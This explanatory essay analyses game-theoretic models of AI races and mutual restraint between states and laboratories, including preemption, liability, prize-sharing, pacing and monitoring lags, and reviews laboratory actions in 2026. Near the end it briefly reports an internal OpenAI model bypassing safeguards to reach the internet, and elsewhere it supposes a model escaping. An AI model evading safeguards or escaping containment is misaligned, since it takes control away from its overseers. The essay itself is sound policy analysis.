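Katzke and Futerman also argue that even very imperfect inspections could be enough to sustain mutual restraint, because it is so much better for both states than a race. In their payoff table, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that its rival will too.

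Another of their examples requires far more confidence in the rival's restraint. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too. Whether imperfect inspections are good enough therefore depends heavily on how much worse a state considers being dominated than joining the race.

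Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. But neither country can bring about mutual restraint alone, and in a stag hunt it is irrational for a country to hold back against a rival it expects to race. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they respond that limits on development and deployment can be verified and independently audited. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) also makes restraint conditional on each side being confident enough that the other is constrained, and proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes to provide that confidence.

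### Companies that race at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how companies divide their resources between speed and safety. In the model, putting resources into speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting them into safety lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. If the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk rises.

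Beyond a critical market size, the firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains in an account from her university's policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well compete and hope to win. The LessWrong game has the same pattern when q is 20%. Building superintelligence is worth −1 on average even to a player sure of winning, yet a player whose rival races gets −1.8 by racing and −2.6 by pausing. A company that warns of catastrophe while racing towards it may therefore be sincere, since it may prefer mutual restraint but not expect it.

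In the model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on risk changes direction at the critical market size. With few firms, extra resources can make the race safer because firms spend some of them on safety. Limits on computing power could therefore increase risk in a concentrated industry. A firm in the model also has a reason to commit to caution if it can do so credibly, because its competitors would respond by slowing down.

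It is less clear whether additional competitors always make matters worse. *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn 2025) presents an earlier model in which the danger arises once there are two competitors, and adding more reduces recklessness. These opposite results are a reason to be cautious about policies that try to make AI safer by merging companies.

### Do leaders value victory too much?

All these arguments for restraint could fail if leaders valued victory more, or feared catastrophe less, than the thresholds require. With a |D| of 9, raising W from 1 to 9 raises the threshold from 10% to 50%. A commenter on the LessWrong post suggests that winning could be as good as catastrophe is bad, since the winner could use the universe's resources to pursue its own values. Few politicians think on that scale, but the commenter adds that a leader who hopes superintelligence will cure ageing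 may fear dying during a long pause. If a mutual pause were worth −0.5 instead of 0, the threshold with W at 1 would rise from 10% to 15%.

Leaders may also see defeat as tolerable. If a safe rival's victory meant a loss of only 0.5, both players would prefer a mutual race to a mutual pause whenever q was below about 2.7%. Game theorists call this a deadlock. Inspections would then achieve nothing, because neither side would want an agreement.

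According to the post, Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more. If they think catastrophe is more than nine times as bad as winning is good, they are in a stag hunt by their own estimates. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that the risk is not zero, which is compatible with either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma.

Politicians' statements are harder to interpret. According to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), President Trump has repeatedly said that the nation that leads in AI "wins", which suggests a high W. His adviser David Sacks argues that the United States can neither trust China nor verify its promises. That is a reason not to pause in a stag hunt, but it would be irrelevant in a prisoner's dilemma. Sacks also says that China has already rejected a slowdown, while the former Chinese ambassador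 Cui Tiankai speaks of a growing need for cooperation. These statements may be bargaining positions, so they are weak evidence of what either government would do if it could verify the other's restraint.

Rendall and colleagues warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind. That choice would fit a stag hunt as well as a prisoner's dilemma, because an official who believes the rival will race anyway would race in either game. In a stag hunt, the official might choose differently if the rival had verifiably stopped. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic about races already under way, finding that even an existential danger may not deter players.

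Disagreement about the danger could also prevent restraint. Suppose two governments face the payoffs in the LessWrong game, but one puts q at 5% and the other at 20%. The confident government races whatever its rival does, and the worried government's best reply is to race too, so mutual racing is the only equilibrium. Polborn finds something similar when players value the prize differently. They all choose the same level of activity, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels can be equilibria. Evidence of danger that persuades only the more cautious government would therefore not stop the race.

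## Does a shared catastrophe deter players who are already racing?

In the games above, each player makes a single choice between racing and holding back. Once a race is under way, each side mostly has to decide when to deploy a system that may not be safe yet, knowing that its rival may deploy first. Economists call this a preemption game, because each side wants to move just before the other.

### Why players move earlier than they would like

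In *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985), the standard analysis, two firms decide when to adopt a new technology. Adoption gets cheaper over time, which is a reason to wait, but the firm that adopts first takes business from its rival. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002) explains the reasoning step by step.

Suppose adopting first is worth 10 in December and 1 less for each month earlier, while adopting second is always worth 4. If both firms plan to adopt in December, each has an even chance of being first and can expect 7. If one firm moves in November instead, it gets 9. Its rival can foresee this and would move in October, and so on. If the firms can act at any moment, the process stops only in June, when leading is worth 4, the same as following. Both end up with 4, although they could have averaged 7 by waiting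 until December.

This result holds only if the firms see each other's moves immediately and cannot commit to a date. In an earlier model where firms commit to dates, the first mover keeps its advantage. Fudenberg and Tirole also found that if the gain from moving first is small enough, both firms adopting late is an equilibrium. According to *Innovation in a generalized timing game* (Smirnov and Wait, 2013), Fudenberg and Tirole thought that an equilibrium better for everyone would be a natural one for firms to settle on.

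Hoppe describes another exception, in which a new technology is likely to fail and a firm can learn from its rival's attempt, so each would rather let the other go first. A slightly lower chance of success can then turn a preemption game into a waiting game and leave both firms better off. AI companies could also end up waiting if a failure would hurt only the company responsible, but not if it would be a catastrophe that left nobody to learn from it.

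People behave roughly as the theory predicts. *Preemption Games* (Anderson, Friedman and Oprea, 2010) describes a laboratory experiment in which the first investor to seize an opportunity took everything. The working-paper version reports 72 participants and 600 three-player games. Competition drastically lowered the value at which people invested. Participants adjusted their timing to how the opportunity's value was growing when they had no rivals, but hardly did so when they were competing. The experiment supports the idea that rivalry makes people hurry, but it did not test whether they would still hurry if the winner might ruin everyone.

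### Tan's model

The finance scholar David Tan adds that danger in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two states compete to deploy AGI, by which he means a system that far surpasses humans. The first to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower. The technology is worth V if it is safe, the leader pays a cost I to deploy it, and the follower receives a share S of its value. With probability q it causes a catastrophe that costs each side D. More time for safety research lowers q, quickly at first and then more slowly. The average payoffs are

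Leader: (1 − S)(1 − q)V − qD − I

Follower: S(1 − q)V − qD

The follower is no safer for having waited, so qD appears in both lines. When Tan sets the two payoffs equal to find the point where a player stops caring whether it leads or follows, qD cancels. What remains is the preemption threshold, the value of V above which leading is better than following:

I / ((1 − 2S)(1 − q))

D is not in this formula, so the catastrophe, however bad, gives a player no reason to prefer following to leading. The same is true in the LessWrong game, where a player whose rival races gains 1 − q by racing too, whatever the size of the catastrophe.

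The survival threshold is the value of V above which deployment is worth more than nothing to the leader, counting its own losses in a catastrophe:

(I + qD) / ((1 − S)(1 − q))

This threshold does rise with D. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region" because a player there would rather lead than follow, even though it expects to lose by leading. If the follower gets nothing, the region exists whenever there is any risk of catastrophe.

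Suppose S is 0, I is 1, q is 50%, V is 10 and D is 20. The preemption threshold is 1/0.5 = 2 and the survival threshold is (1 + 10)/0.5 = 22, so a prize of 10 falls between them. Leading yields 5 − 10 − 1 = −6 and following yields −10, so a state that is sure its rival is about to deploy should deploy first.

If D doubles to 40, the survival threshold rises to 42, the preemption threshold stays at 2, and the region between them widens from 20 to 40. (Tan's Proposition 3 subtracts the survival threshold from the preemption threshold instead, which would make the width negative and shrinking.) Players do not deploy in more situations, because the preemption threshold has not moved, but the leader expects to regret more of the deployments.

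In *The nuclear fallacy*, an article for a general audience, Tan claims that Washington and Beijing are already in this region. He says both know the technology is unsafe, but each is more afraid that the other will get it first. In his paper, Tan also places the present race there, but he concedes that neither D nor the chance of safe deployment can be observed in practice.

### What if both sides wait?

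The comparison between −6 and −10 omits the case where neither state deploys and each gets 0, the value the survival threshold already assigns to not deploying. A state that expects its rival to wait gets 0 by waiting and −6 by deploying, so it should wait too. Mutual waiting is therefore self-enforcing in the example, as mutual restraint is in a stag hunt. The cancellation makes deploying the better choice only for a state that expects its rival to deploy.

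If the state is unsure whether its rival will deploy, the size of the catastrophe matters again. Let p be the probability that the rival will deploy if the state does not. Deploying first yields −6 and waiting yields −10p on average, so deploying is better only if p is above 60%. The table shows how this threshold changes with D when the other numbers stay the same.

| Harm to each side (D) | Preemption threshold | Survival threshold | Leading | Following | Deploy first only if the rival is this likely to deploy |
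|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 22 | −6 | −10 | 60% |
| 100 | 2 | 102 | −46 | −50 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1,002 | −496 | −500 | 99.2% |

A larger catastrophe does deter a player in this model, except one that is certain its rival will deploy anyway.

Tan replies that the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, in which mutual restraint is an equilibrium if acceleration lowers payoffs enough, describes the conditions before a race begins. In his own game the race is already under way, and the rival accelerates by default. But that default is an assumption about the rival and can't be derived from the payoffs. The argument also moves from acceleration to deployment, and a laboratory can train models as fast as possible and still keep a finished one switched off because it looks dangerous.

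The older preemption games offer a better argument for pessimism. Suppose the prize is growing steadily and both states know it will eventually pass 22, where deployment becomes worthwhile even if the rival waits. If both plan to deploy when it reaches 30, the leader will get 4 and the follower −10. With an even chance of being first, each can expect −3. Deploying alone at 29 yields 3.5, so each would rather move earlier. The same logic applies at lower values. If both plan to deploy at 11, each can expect −7.75, while moving at 10 yields −6. With small enough steps, the planned deployment moves back to the preemption threshold of 2, where leading and following are both worth −10.

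Mutual waiting is therefore secure only while neither side expects deployment to become worthwhile in its own right. Safer technology could undo it, just as a bigger prize could. If V stays at 10, deployment becomes worthwhile once q falls below 30%, and states that see steady progress towards that point have the same reason to try to deploy first. They would lose that reason if progress came in large jumps. If a single breakthrough were about to cut q from 50% to 10%, even the follower would get −2 afterwards, which is better than the −6 from deploying beforehand. Tan doesn't analyse this, because he compares payoffs at one moment and leaves the best time to deploy for future research.

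A winner-takes-all prize does not always make rivals rush to start. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 1999) models two firms that can each start research towards the same patent, which goes to whichever makes the discovery first. Discovery is random, so the firm that starts first may still lose. Under some conditions, one firm starts well before the other. Under others, there are equilibria in which both hold off, and in the best of these they wait even longer than a firm with no rival would. Each waits because it knows that if it starts, the other will start at once, which would only bring forward an expensive race.

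The decision to begin a crash programme resembles the decision in this model, because the rival still has time to respond. In Tan's game, deployment settles the outcome, so the rival cannot respond. Restraint may therefore be easier to sustain before the final sprint than during it. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) also starts from the competitive pressure in preemption games, but examines how far rivals push a dangerous technology before they stop.

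Doubt about a rival's ability could also slow the race. Hoppe cites a model in which uncertainty about whether the other firm can innovate delays the first adoption, because a firm has less to fear from a rival that may be unable to move. Tan expects uncertainty about how close the rival is to deployment to have the opposite effect. Both could be true. A state can relax if it thinks its rival may be far behind, but if it knows the rival is capable and doesn't know whether it will be ready next week or next year, it has to worry about next week.

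### Players who think they are safer

In the basic model both states have the same chance of causing a catastrophe. Tan then lets a player believe that its own AI would be safer than its rival's. With S at 0, the advantage of leading over following becomes

(1 − q of self)V − I + D × (q of rival − q of self)

He calls the last term the "saviour premium". Suppose a state puts its own q at 50% and its rival's at 60%. With D at 20, the premium is 2. Leading still yields −6, but following now yields −12. The state should therefore deploy first if it is more than 50% sure that its rival would otherwise deploy, compared with 60% before. If it is certain, it should deploy even if the technology is worth nothing, because that would yield −11, which is better than the −12 from letting its rival deploy a slightly more dangerous version.

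D no longer cancels here, and a larger D encourages racing. Among players who are sure that a rival will deploy, those who fear catastrophe most have the strongest reason to deploy first. Tan sees this reasoning in how Amodei, Musk and Altman have justified their companies' part in the race. Two rivals can each believe that they would deploy more safely than the other, though at most one of them can be right.

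By the same formula, the state would prefer to follow a rival it thought was safe enough, with q below 30%. A state could therefore weaken a rival's reason to rush by showing the rival its own safety work. This would help less if the rival considered defeat itself a disaster. The model leaves out that possibility by giving a follower a payoff of 0 whenever the leader's AI is safe.

### Nuclear weapons and warning shots

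In *The nuclear fallacy*, Tan argues that the logic of nuclear deterrence will not carry over to AGI. His paper gives the formal version. In a nuclear standoff, a state that waits survives, so waiting is worth 0. The prize that would justify a first strike is then

(I + qD) / (1 − q)

where q is now the chance that the strike fails to destroy the enemy's arsenal. This threshold rises with D, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent.

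The formula is the same as the survival threshold with S at 0 because both set the value of waiting at 0. The contrast between nuclear weapons and AGI therefore comes from Tan's assumption that, if the state waits, a nuclear rival will not strike but an AGI rival will deploy. If a nuclear rival were certain to strike, waiting would be ruinous in the nuclear case too.

He has a reason for treating them differently. A nuclear power that strikes first invites retaliation, so its enemy can expect it to hold back. In his model, nobody retaliates against the first state to deploy AGI, because a safe AGI gives that state complete dominance. This is a real difference, but it depends on a short lead providing a decisive advantage, which Fearon and others doubt.

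Tan also doubts that a "warning shot" would stop the race by bringing about cooperation, as some people expect. A warning shot is a limited disaster, such as an AI trading agent that crashes the financial system or a grid controller that cuts power to hospitals. Tan argues that it would mainly raise estimates of D, which cancels, and that it would speed up the race among players who each think themselves safer. It would help only if it led governments to change the payoffs.

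This is too strong if players are unsure what their rivals will do. A disaster that raised estimates of D from 20 to 100 would raise the certainty a state needs before deploying first from 60% to 92%. If a disaster instead raised estimates of q from 50% to 75% and D stayed at 20, the preemption threshold would only rise from 2 to 4, but the required certainty would rise to 90%. And if both governments saw the same disaster, each would have some reason to think the other had become more cautious. A disaster would deter them least once each was convinced that the other was about to deploy.

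### Making the leader pay or share

Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs. One is private liability, a loss that falls on the leader alone and so does not cancel out. A developer would place money in escrow or in a catastrophe bond before deploying, and would forfeit the money if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. The penalty has to apply at deployment because nobody could collect it after an existential catastrophe.

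Tan calculates how much liability would make the leader as careful as a planner who cared about both sides. The planner counts the catastrophe twice, so in the example it would deploy only if the prize exceeded (1 + 20)/0.5 = 42. The leader would have the same threshold if its liability were 2D, or 40. Tan admits that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and thinks the mechanism suits disasters that are severe but survivable.

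A much smaller sum could still remove the incentive to jump ahead at today's prize. With V at 10, leading is worth 4 more than following, and a liability of 8 that falls due half the time cancels that advantage. The amount needed depends on the prize and on q, but not on D. In Tan's equation, a developer loses the money only if the AI turns out to be unsafe, but his text says that an uncertified developer loses it whatever happens, in which case 4 would be enough. With a prize like world dominance, however, even these sums would become enormous, and Tan notes that a leader might see the forfeited money as a fair price for it. A government could impose such a rule on its own companies, but no higher authority could impose one on the United States and China, and a winner with a decisive advantage could take its money back.

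The other remedy is to share the prize, for example through a windfall clause, a promise made in advance to distribute some of the gains from AGI. In the example, leading is worth no more than following once the follower's share reaches 40%, since both then yield −8. To match the planner's threshold, the share has to be 10/21, or about 48%. An equal split would remove the incentive to lead altogether.

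Promising the follower a small share of a large prize does little to discourage leading. With V at 1,000, the follower's share must reach 49.9% before leading and following are equally good, because even a slightly larger share of a huge prize is worth the cost of deploying. Even an equal split doesn't remove the saviour premium. If a state estimates its own q at 50% and its rival's at 60%, it still expects −8.5 from leading and −10 from following under an equal split. Military power is also harder to divide than profits, and the winner would have to keep its promise when nobody could force it to.

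*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the two problems that these remedies address. In its model, laboratories compete for a prize, and each counts only its own fraction of the danger that its research creates for all of them. With three laboratories, they race at a research share of 50%. The share would fall to 3.1% if each counted the full danger of its own research, as under perfect liability. Without the contest for the prize, it would fall to 0.33%, though the probability of catastrophe would still be 12%. The model was fitted to the 50% figure, so only the comparison is informative. It suggests that either remedy, if complete, could remove most of the racing, and that the contest is the more important cause.

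Both remedies need inspectors, if only to establish who deployed what and whether it had a certificate. Tan thinks inspections would also ease the pressure early in a race, because a leader that knows its rival is far from ready can take time over safety. Near the end they could increase the pressure, because a state that learns its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system of its own. Tan would pair inspections with prize-sharing to weaken that motive. Prize-sharing works only if the state that is behind believes the winner will share.

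## Could rivals who watch each other stop or slow down together?

Each state in Tan's game makes one irreversible move. Most of a real race happens before any such move, while companies are training one model after another and can watch their rivals and change course. If one company stopped and the others could see it, they might stop too.

*Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Andrew Koh and Drew Fudenberg, works out how far competition would then push a dangerous technology. Fudenberg also co-wrote the standard analysis of preemption.

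### When everyone can see a stop

Two firms develop the same technology. Each advances at a fixed speed until it stops, and a firm that has stopped cannot restart. A firm's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's. As long as either firm is advancing, a disaster could end both firms' profits for good. The hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that the disaster happens given that it hasn't yet, depends only on the leading firm's progress and never falls as that firm advances. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from what they have built.

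Another year of progress raises all of a firm's future profits by some percentage but also exposes them to the hazard. If its rival has stopped, the firm should continue as long as the percentage gain is larger than the hazard rate.

Suppose a year of progress raises a firm's profits by 20%, and the hazard starts at zero and rises by 4 percentage points with each year of progress. The hazard reaches 20% a year, matching the profit gain, at year 5. It has averaged 10% a year over those five years, so the chance that the disaster has already happened is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%.

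If the firms see each other stop immediately, and each knows that the other is rational, no subgame-perfect equilibrium goes past this point. The proof works backwards. Suppose one firm stops at year 5. The other would gain 20% from another year of progress but face a hazard above 20%, so it stops too. Each firm therefore knows that if it stops, its rival will stop at once. If it continues, the best it can hope for is that the rival stays where it is, and even that is worth less than stopping. Backward reasoning leads players to make the dangerous move earlier in a preemption game, but here it limits how far the race goes.

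Neither firm stops sooner, because neither could expect the other to follow. At year 3 the hazard is only 12%, so if one firm stopped, its rival would continue alone until year 5. The danger would be as great as before, and the firm that stopped would have fallen behind.

Both firms would prefer to stop earlier if they could bind each other to it. Suppose a year of the rival's progress costs a firm 10% of its profits. When both advance, each gains only 10% a year, so they would agree to stop at year 2.5, when the hazard reaches 10%. The chance of disaster by then is about 12%. The equilibrium at year 5 is stable, but its risk of disaster is more than three times as high. The public would probably want the firms to stop even earlier than year 2.5, because the firms in this model count a disaster only as lost profits.

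Fiercer rivalry delays the latest point at which the firms could stop. In one of the paper's examples, part of the gain from progress comes from taking a larger share of the market. If this part accounts for 10 of the 20 percentage points and competition for market share becomes twice as intense, the gain rises to 30%. The firms could then continue until year 7.5, when the chance of disaster is about 68%. If the technology is more dangerous, they stop earlier. With a hazard that rose by 8 percentage points a year, the firms in the original example would stop after 2.5 years, with a total risk of 22%. The danger leads these firms to stop because each can expect the other to respond when it does.

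Depending on how profits respond to progress, the firms may stop at different times before the ceiling, but the leader never stops earlier than a monopolist would. In the 20% example, a monopolist would also stop at year 5, so every equilibrium ends there.

### When news travels slowly

A detection lag is the time it takes one firm to learn that its rival's conduct has changed. In the paper's second version of the model, this lag is random, so a firm that has heard nothing can't tell whether its rival is still racing or has stopped and the news hasn't arrived yet. Whoever stops first loses ground until the other notices, and still faces the danger the other creates. If news is slow enough, stopping is not worthwhile against a rival that races until it hears something. Racing forever is then an equilibrium, one in which disaster is certain sooner or later. There are also equilibria in which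 both firms stop.

The paper's numerical example starts past the ceiling, where each firm would stop if the other did. If the unit of time is a year, a firm's own progress raises its profits by 50% a year, its rival's progress lowers them by 25%, and the firm discounts future profits at 10%. The hazard is 100% a year, or a 63% chance of disaster in the first year. A firm's future profits are worth 10 times its current annual profit if both firms stop now, about 1.18 times if both race until disaster, and 0.74 times if it stops and its rival never does.

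A firm that stops therefore risks losing 0.44 for the chance to gain 8.8. Because the possible gain is so much larger than the possible loss, racing forever is self-enforcing only if the average lag exceeds 15 years, by which time the disaster would almost certainly have happened. On these numbers, delayed news alone could not keep two firms racing if each were sure the other was rational.

The firms could still stop late. Each would rather stop second, because the last to stop ends up slightly ahead, so they try to outwait each other. The paper proves that once news is fast enough, the average overshoot past the ceiling is at most roughly proportional to the lag in news. With the example's numbers, the limit is about 15 days if news takes a day on average, and about five months if it takes a week. The actual overshoot could be much smaller. If every rate in the model were ten times higher,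 all these times would be ten times shorter.

### When each doubts the other

Doubt about the rival is a bigger obstacle to stopping together. In the paper's third version, each firm might face a "crazy" rival that never stops. A rival that denied the danger, or wanted to win whatever the risk, would behave the same way.

The firms now have two ways to coordinate. They can both stop on an agreed date, or one can stop first and rely on a rational rival to follow when it notices. In the example above, each method requires a minimum confidence that the rival is rational:

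| Average detection lag | Confidence needed to stop on an agreed date | Confidence needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 6.9% | 30% |
| 2 years | 8.7% | 17% |
| 1 year | 12% | 11% |
| 6 months | 18% | 7.9% |
| 1 month | 52% | 5.2% |

With a two-year lag, the outcome depends on how much the firms trust each other. If trust is below 8.7%, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Between 8.7% and 17%, rational firms may stop together on an agreed date, but racing forever is also an equilibrium. Above 17%, a firm would rather stop first than race forever, and the chance that two rational firms never stop falls quickly as trust grows. That chance is at most 24% if each firm is 30% confident in the other, and at most about 4% if each is 50% confident.

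Faster news makes an agreed stopping date harder to keep. A firm can cheat by racing past the date until it hears that its rival has really stopped. This protects it from a rival that never stops, but adds some danger while it waits for news. The added danger is large when news takes years, but when news takes weeks it is so small that each firm would rather wait and check, and the agreement fails. Faster news does make it easier for one firm to stop first, because a rational rival will follow sooner.

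Better monitoring can destroy cooperation before making it possible again. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8.3% chance that the other is rational. If monitoring lags by four years, they can stop on an agreed date. If the lag is two years or one, neither an agreed date nor stopping first works, and both race to disaster. If it is six months, stopping first becomes worthwhile. Even then, the paper's bound allows up to a 90% chance that two rational firms never stop. If each firm thought there was a 50% chance that the other was rational, the bound would be below 1%.

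The required confidence is low because racing is so disastrous in this example. If the hazard were 60% a year instead of 100%, the confidence needed to stop first when news is instant would rise from about 5% to 13%.

### When companies can slow down and speed up again

Real companies can resume after a pause, so the proof of the ceiling does not apply to them directly. *Racing to Ruin* notes that if firms could restart, the threat of restarting might sustain a stop before the ceiling, but it might also sustain a race beyond it.

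The danger may also continue after firms stop, for example if an existing model could still escape. Suppose another year of progress raises a firm's profits by 20% and permanently adds 4 percentage points to the hazard, and the firm discounts the future at 10%. If the hazard is 5%, the extra year lowers the firm's value by about 5%, so it should stop. If the hazard is already 20%, the extra year raises the firm's value by about 6%, because the firm has less of a future left to lose. In this version, a severe danger that has stopped growing gives no firm a reason to stop.

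*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can choose any speed between zero and full speed and change it at any time. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed fraction g of full speed. There is a hazard only while the leading firm is above the threshold, and it continues during a pause until the threshold catches up. Firms that pace themselves stay level with the threshold.

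Let α be the percentage gain from a firm's own progress, β the loss from the same progress by its rival, and λ the hazard above the threshold. (If the hazard varies, λ is the constant hazard that would make racing equally attractive.) When strategies depend only on the current state, the theorem gives three regions:

- If λ < (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing by firms level with the threshold is not.
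- If λ lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If λ > (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

Racing brings 1 − g more progress per year than pacing. When both firms make that progress, each gains α − β from it, so racing together and pacing together are equally good at the lower cutoff. Above the upper cutoff, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. The table gives the regions when α is 20% and β is 10%.

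| Speed of safety progress (g) | Racing only | Racing or pacing | Pacing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | below 7.5% a year | 7.5% to 15% | above 15% |
| 0.5 | below 5% | 5% to 10% | above 10% |
| 0.75 | below 2.5% | 2.5% to 5% | above 5% |

With g at 0.5 and a hazard of 4% a year, firms race despite a 33% risk of disaster within ten years. They would pace more readily if they counted harm to others as well as lost profits. Faster safety research helps because it reduces the gain from racing. If the hazard is 6%, raising g from 0.5 to 0.75 eliminates the racing equilibrium.

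The middle region resembles a stag hunt. In one of the paper's examples, a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up. If the rival then slows down too, both stay safe for good. If the rival keeps racing, the leader goes back to racing and earns a total of 0.3396 times its initial profit rate, only about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would have earned by racing from the start.

Pacing is harder for a leader that values its lead for its own sake, because the strategy lets the follower race until it draws level. Pacing also has to begin early enough. If the frontier is already far above the threshold, waiting for safety to catch up is so slow and dangerous that the firms race even under the pacing strategy.

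Fudenberg and Koh consider a grim trigger, the threat to race forever after any breach. If the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat can sustain permanent pacing only where both firms prefer pacing together to racing together. That preference was already enough without memory of past conduct, so remembering it does not make permanent pacing possible in any new cases.

### Hidden models

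A company can use a model internally for months before anyone outside knows what it can do. The paper represents this with a fixed lag before a new model is deployed and becomes visible. During the lag, a firm can race in secret while its rival paces. By the time the rival finds out, the racing firm has a lead of (1 − g) times the lag, and it keeps that lead even if the rival also starts racing.

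Pacing can survive more secrecy when the hazard is higher. With α at 20%, β at 10%, g at 0.5 and a discount rate of 15%, pacing fails even with full openness if the hazard is below 5% a year. It survives a lag of up to ten weeks at 5.1%, about one year at 5.5% and 4.7 years at 7%. Above 10%, it survives any lag. Secrecy therefore does the most harm when firms only slightly prefer pacing to racing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access to its unreleased models, could in effect shorten the lag.

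### What the models leave out

The most important omission from both models is a decisive advantage. Profits in both rise smoothly with progress, and there is no point at which one firm wins. A firm that expected a year of progress to multiply its profits by ten would accept up to a 90% chance of disaster in that year. If the first superintelligence were worth that much to its owner, the ceiling in *Racing to Ruin* could lie beyond superintelligence.

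Everyone in the models also knows and agrees on the hazard. Safety research moves at a fixed speed, so a firm cannot improve g by moving staff to safety work or using better AI for it. Nobody can steal an AI model or attack a rival. Each model has only two firms. The backward reasoning about visible stops extends to more, but every firm must then notice a stop and follow it.

The models are too pessimistic because they leave out the cost of development. In reality, each generation of AI systems costs more than the last. The journalist Reed Albergotti argues that a slowdown would suit the laboratories because of these rising costs, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*.

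### What the laboratories did in 2026

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that all his competitors would pause too. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. These are the preferences of players in a stag hunt, though such statements are easy to make while nobody can test them.

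In February, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its rivals, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This fits the models in which only a developer with a comfortable lead can risk waiting. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, describes a June pledge as applying only if every rival did the same. Yet Anthropic also held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei later wrote that this had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", so the company was at times more willing to lose ground than its policy required.

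In an open letter in July, which Fudenberg and Koh cite, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing AI. They did not ask their employers to stop alone. If these tools let rivals check what each other were doing, they would provide the information that both models depend on.

In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after an internal model bypassed safeguards to reach the internet, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* The pause did not depend on what its rivals did, and OpenAI said it hurt the company's competitive position. OpenAI probably paused because the incident raised its estimate of the danger from its own models. A company may stop for this reason without expecting its rivals to follow.

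Amodei's call for a slower pace the same month won support from several rivals, but the only matching commitment concerned openness. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026) reports that Anthropic had promised to admit embedded evaluators and that Altman followed by pledging that OpenAI would do the same. But evaluators shorten the detection lag only if rivals learn what they find, and Anthropic later redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most useful.

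On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord with President Trump. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The companies acted together, so none had to go first. However, the measures do not limit how fast they develop AI, and the accord is not legally enforceable. It could help later if the auditors' findings revealed that a company was secretly speeding up.

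### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building it, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its makers intend. Amodei wrote that no incident had caused the delay, in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, a six-week delay could use up 12% to 23% of such a lead over China.

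Anthropic paused only part of its work. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued, while the company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving over 100 more. Anthropic also began testing a rule against using any new frontier model, during its first 14 days, for research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait about 60 to 90 days when a model is much more capable than its predecessors, but he still rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable.

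Because the delay did not depend on what rivals did, it is better evidence of restraint than the June pledge. But it is weak evidence that the companies have reached a pacing equilibrium. In the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader may lose very little by slowing down briefly, so a company could try it even if it thought its rivals would probably keep racing.

Rivals also can't verify the delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. The company did disclose a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus it filed in October before selling shares to the public. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the blog accepts that Anthropic delayed something. The prospectus makes the delay more credible, but competitors can't tell from it how much research continued in the meantime.

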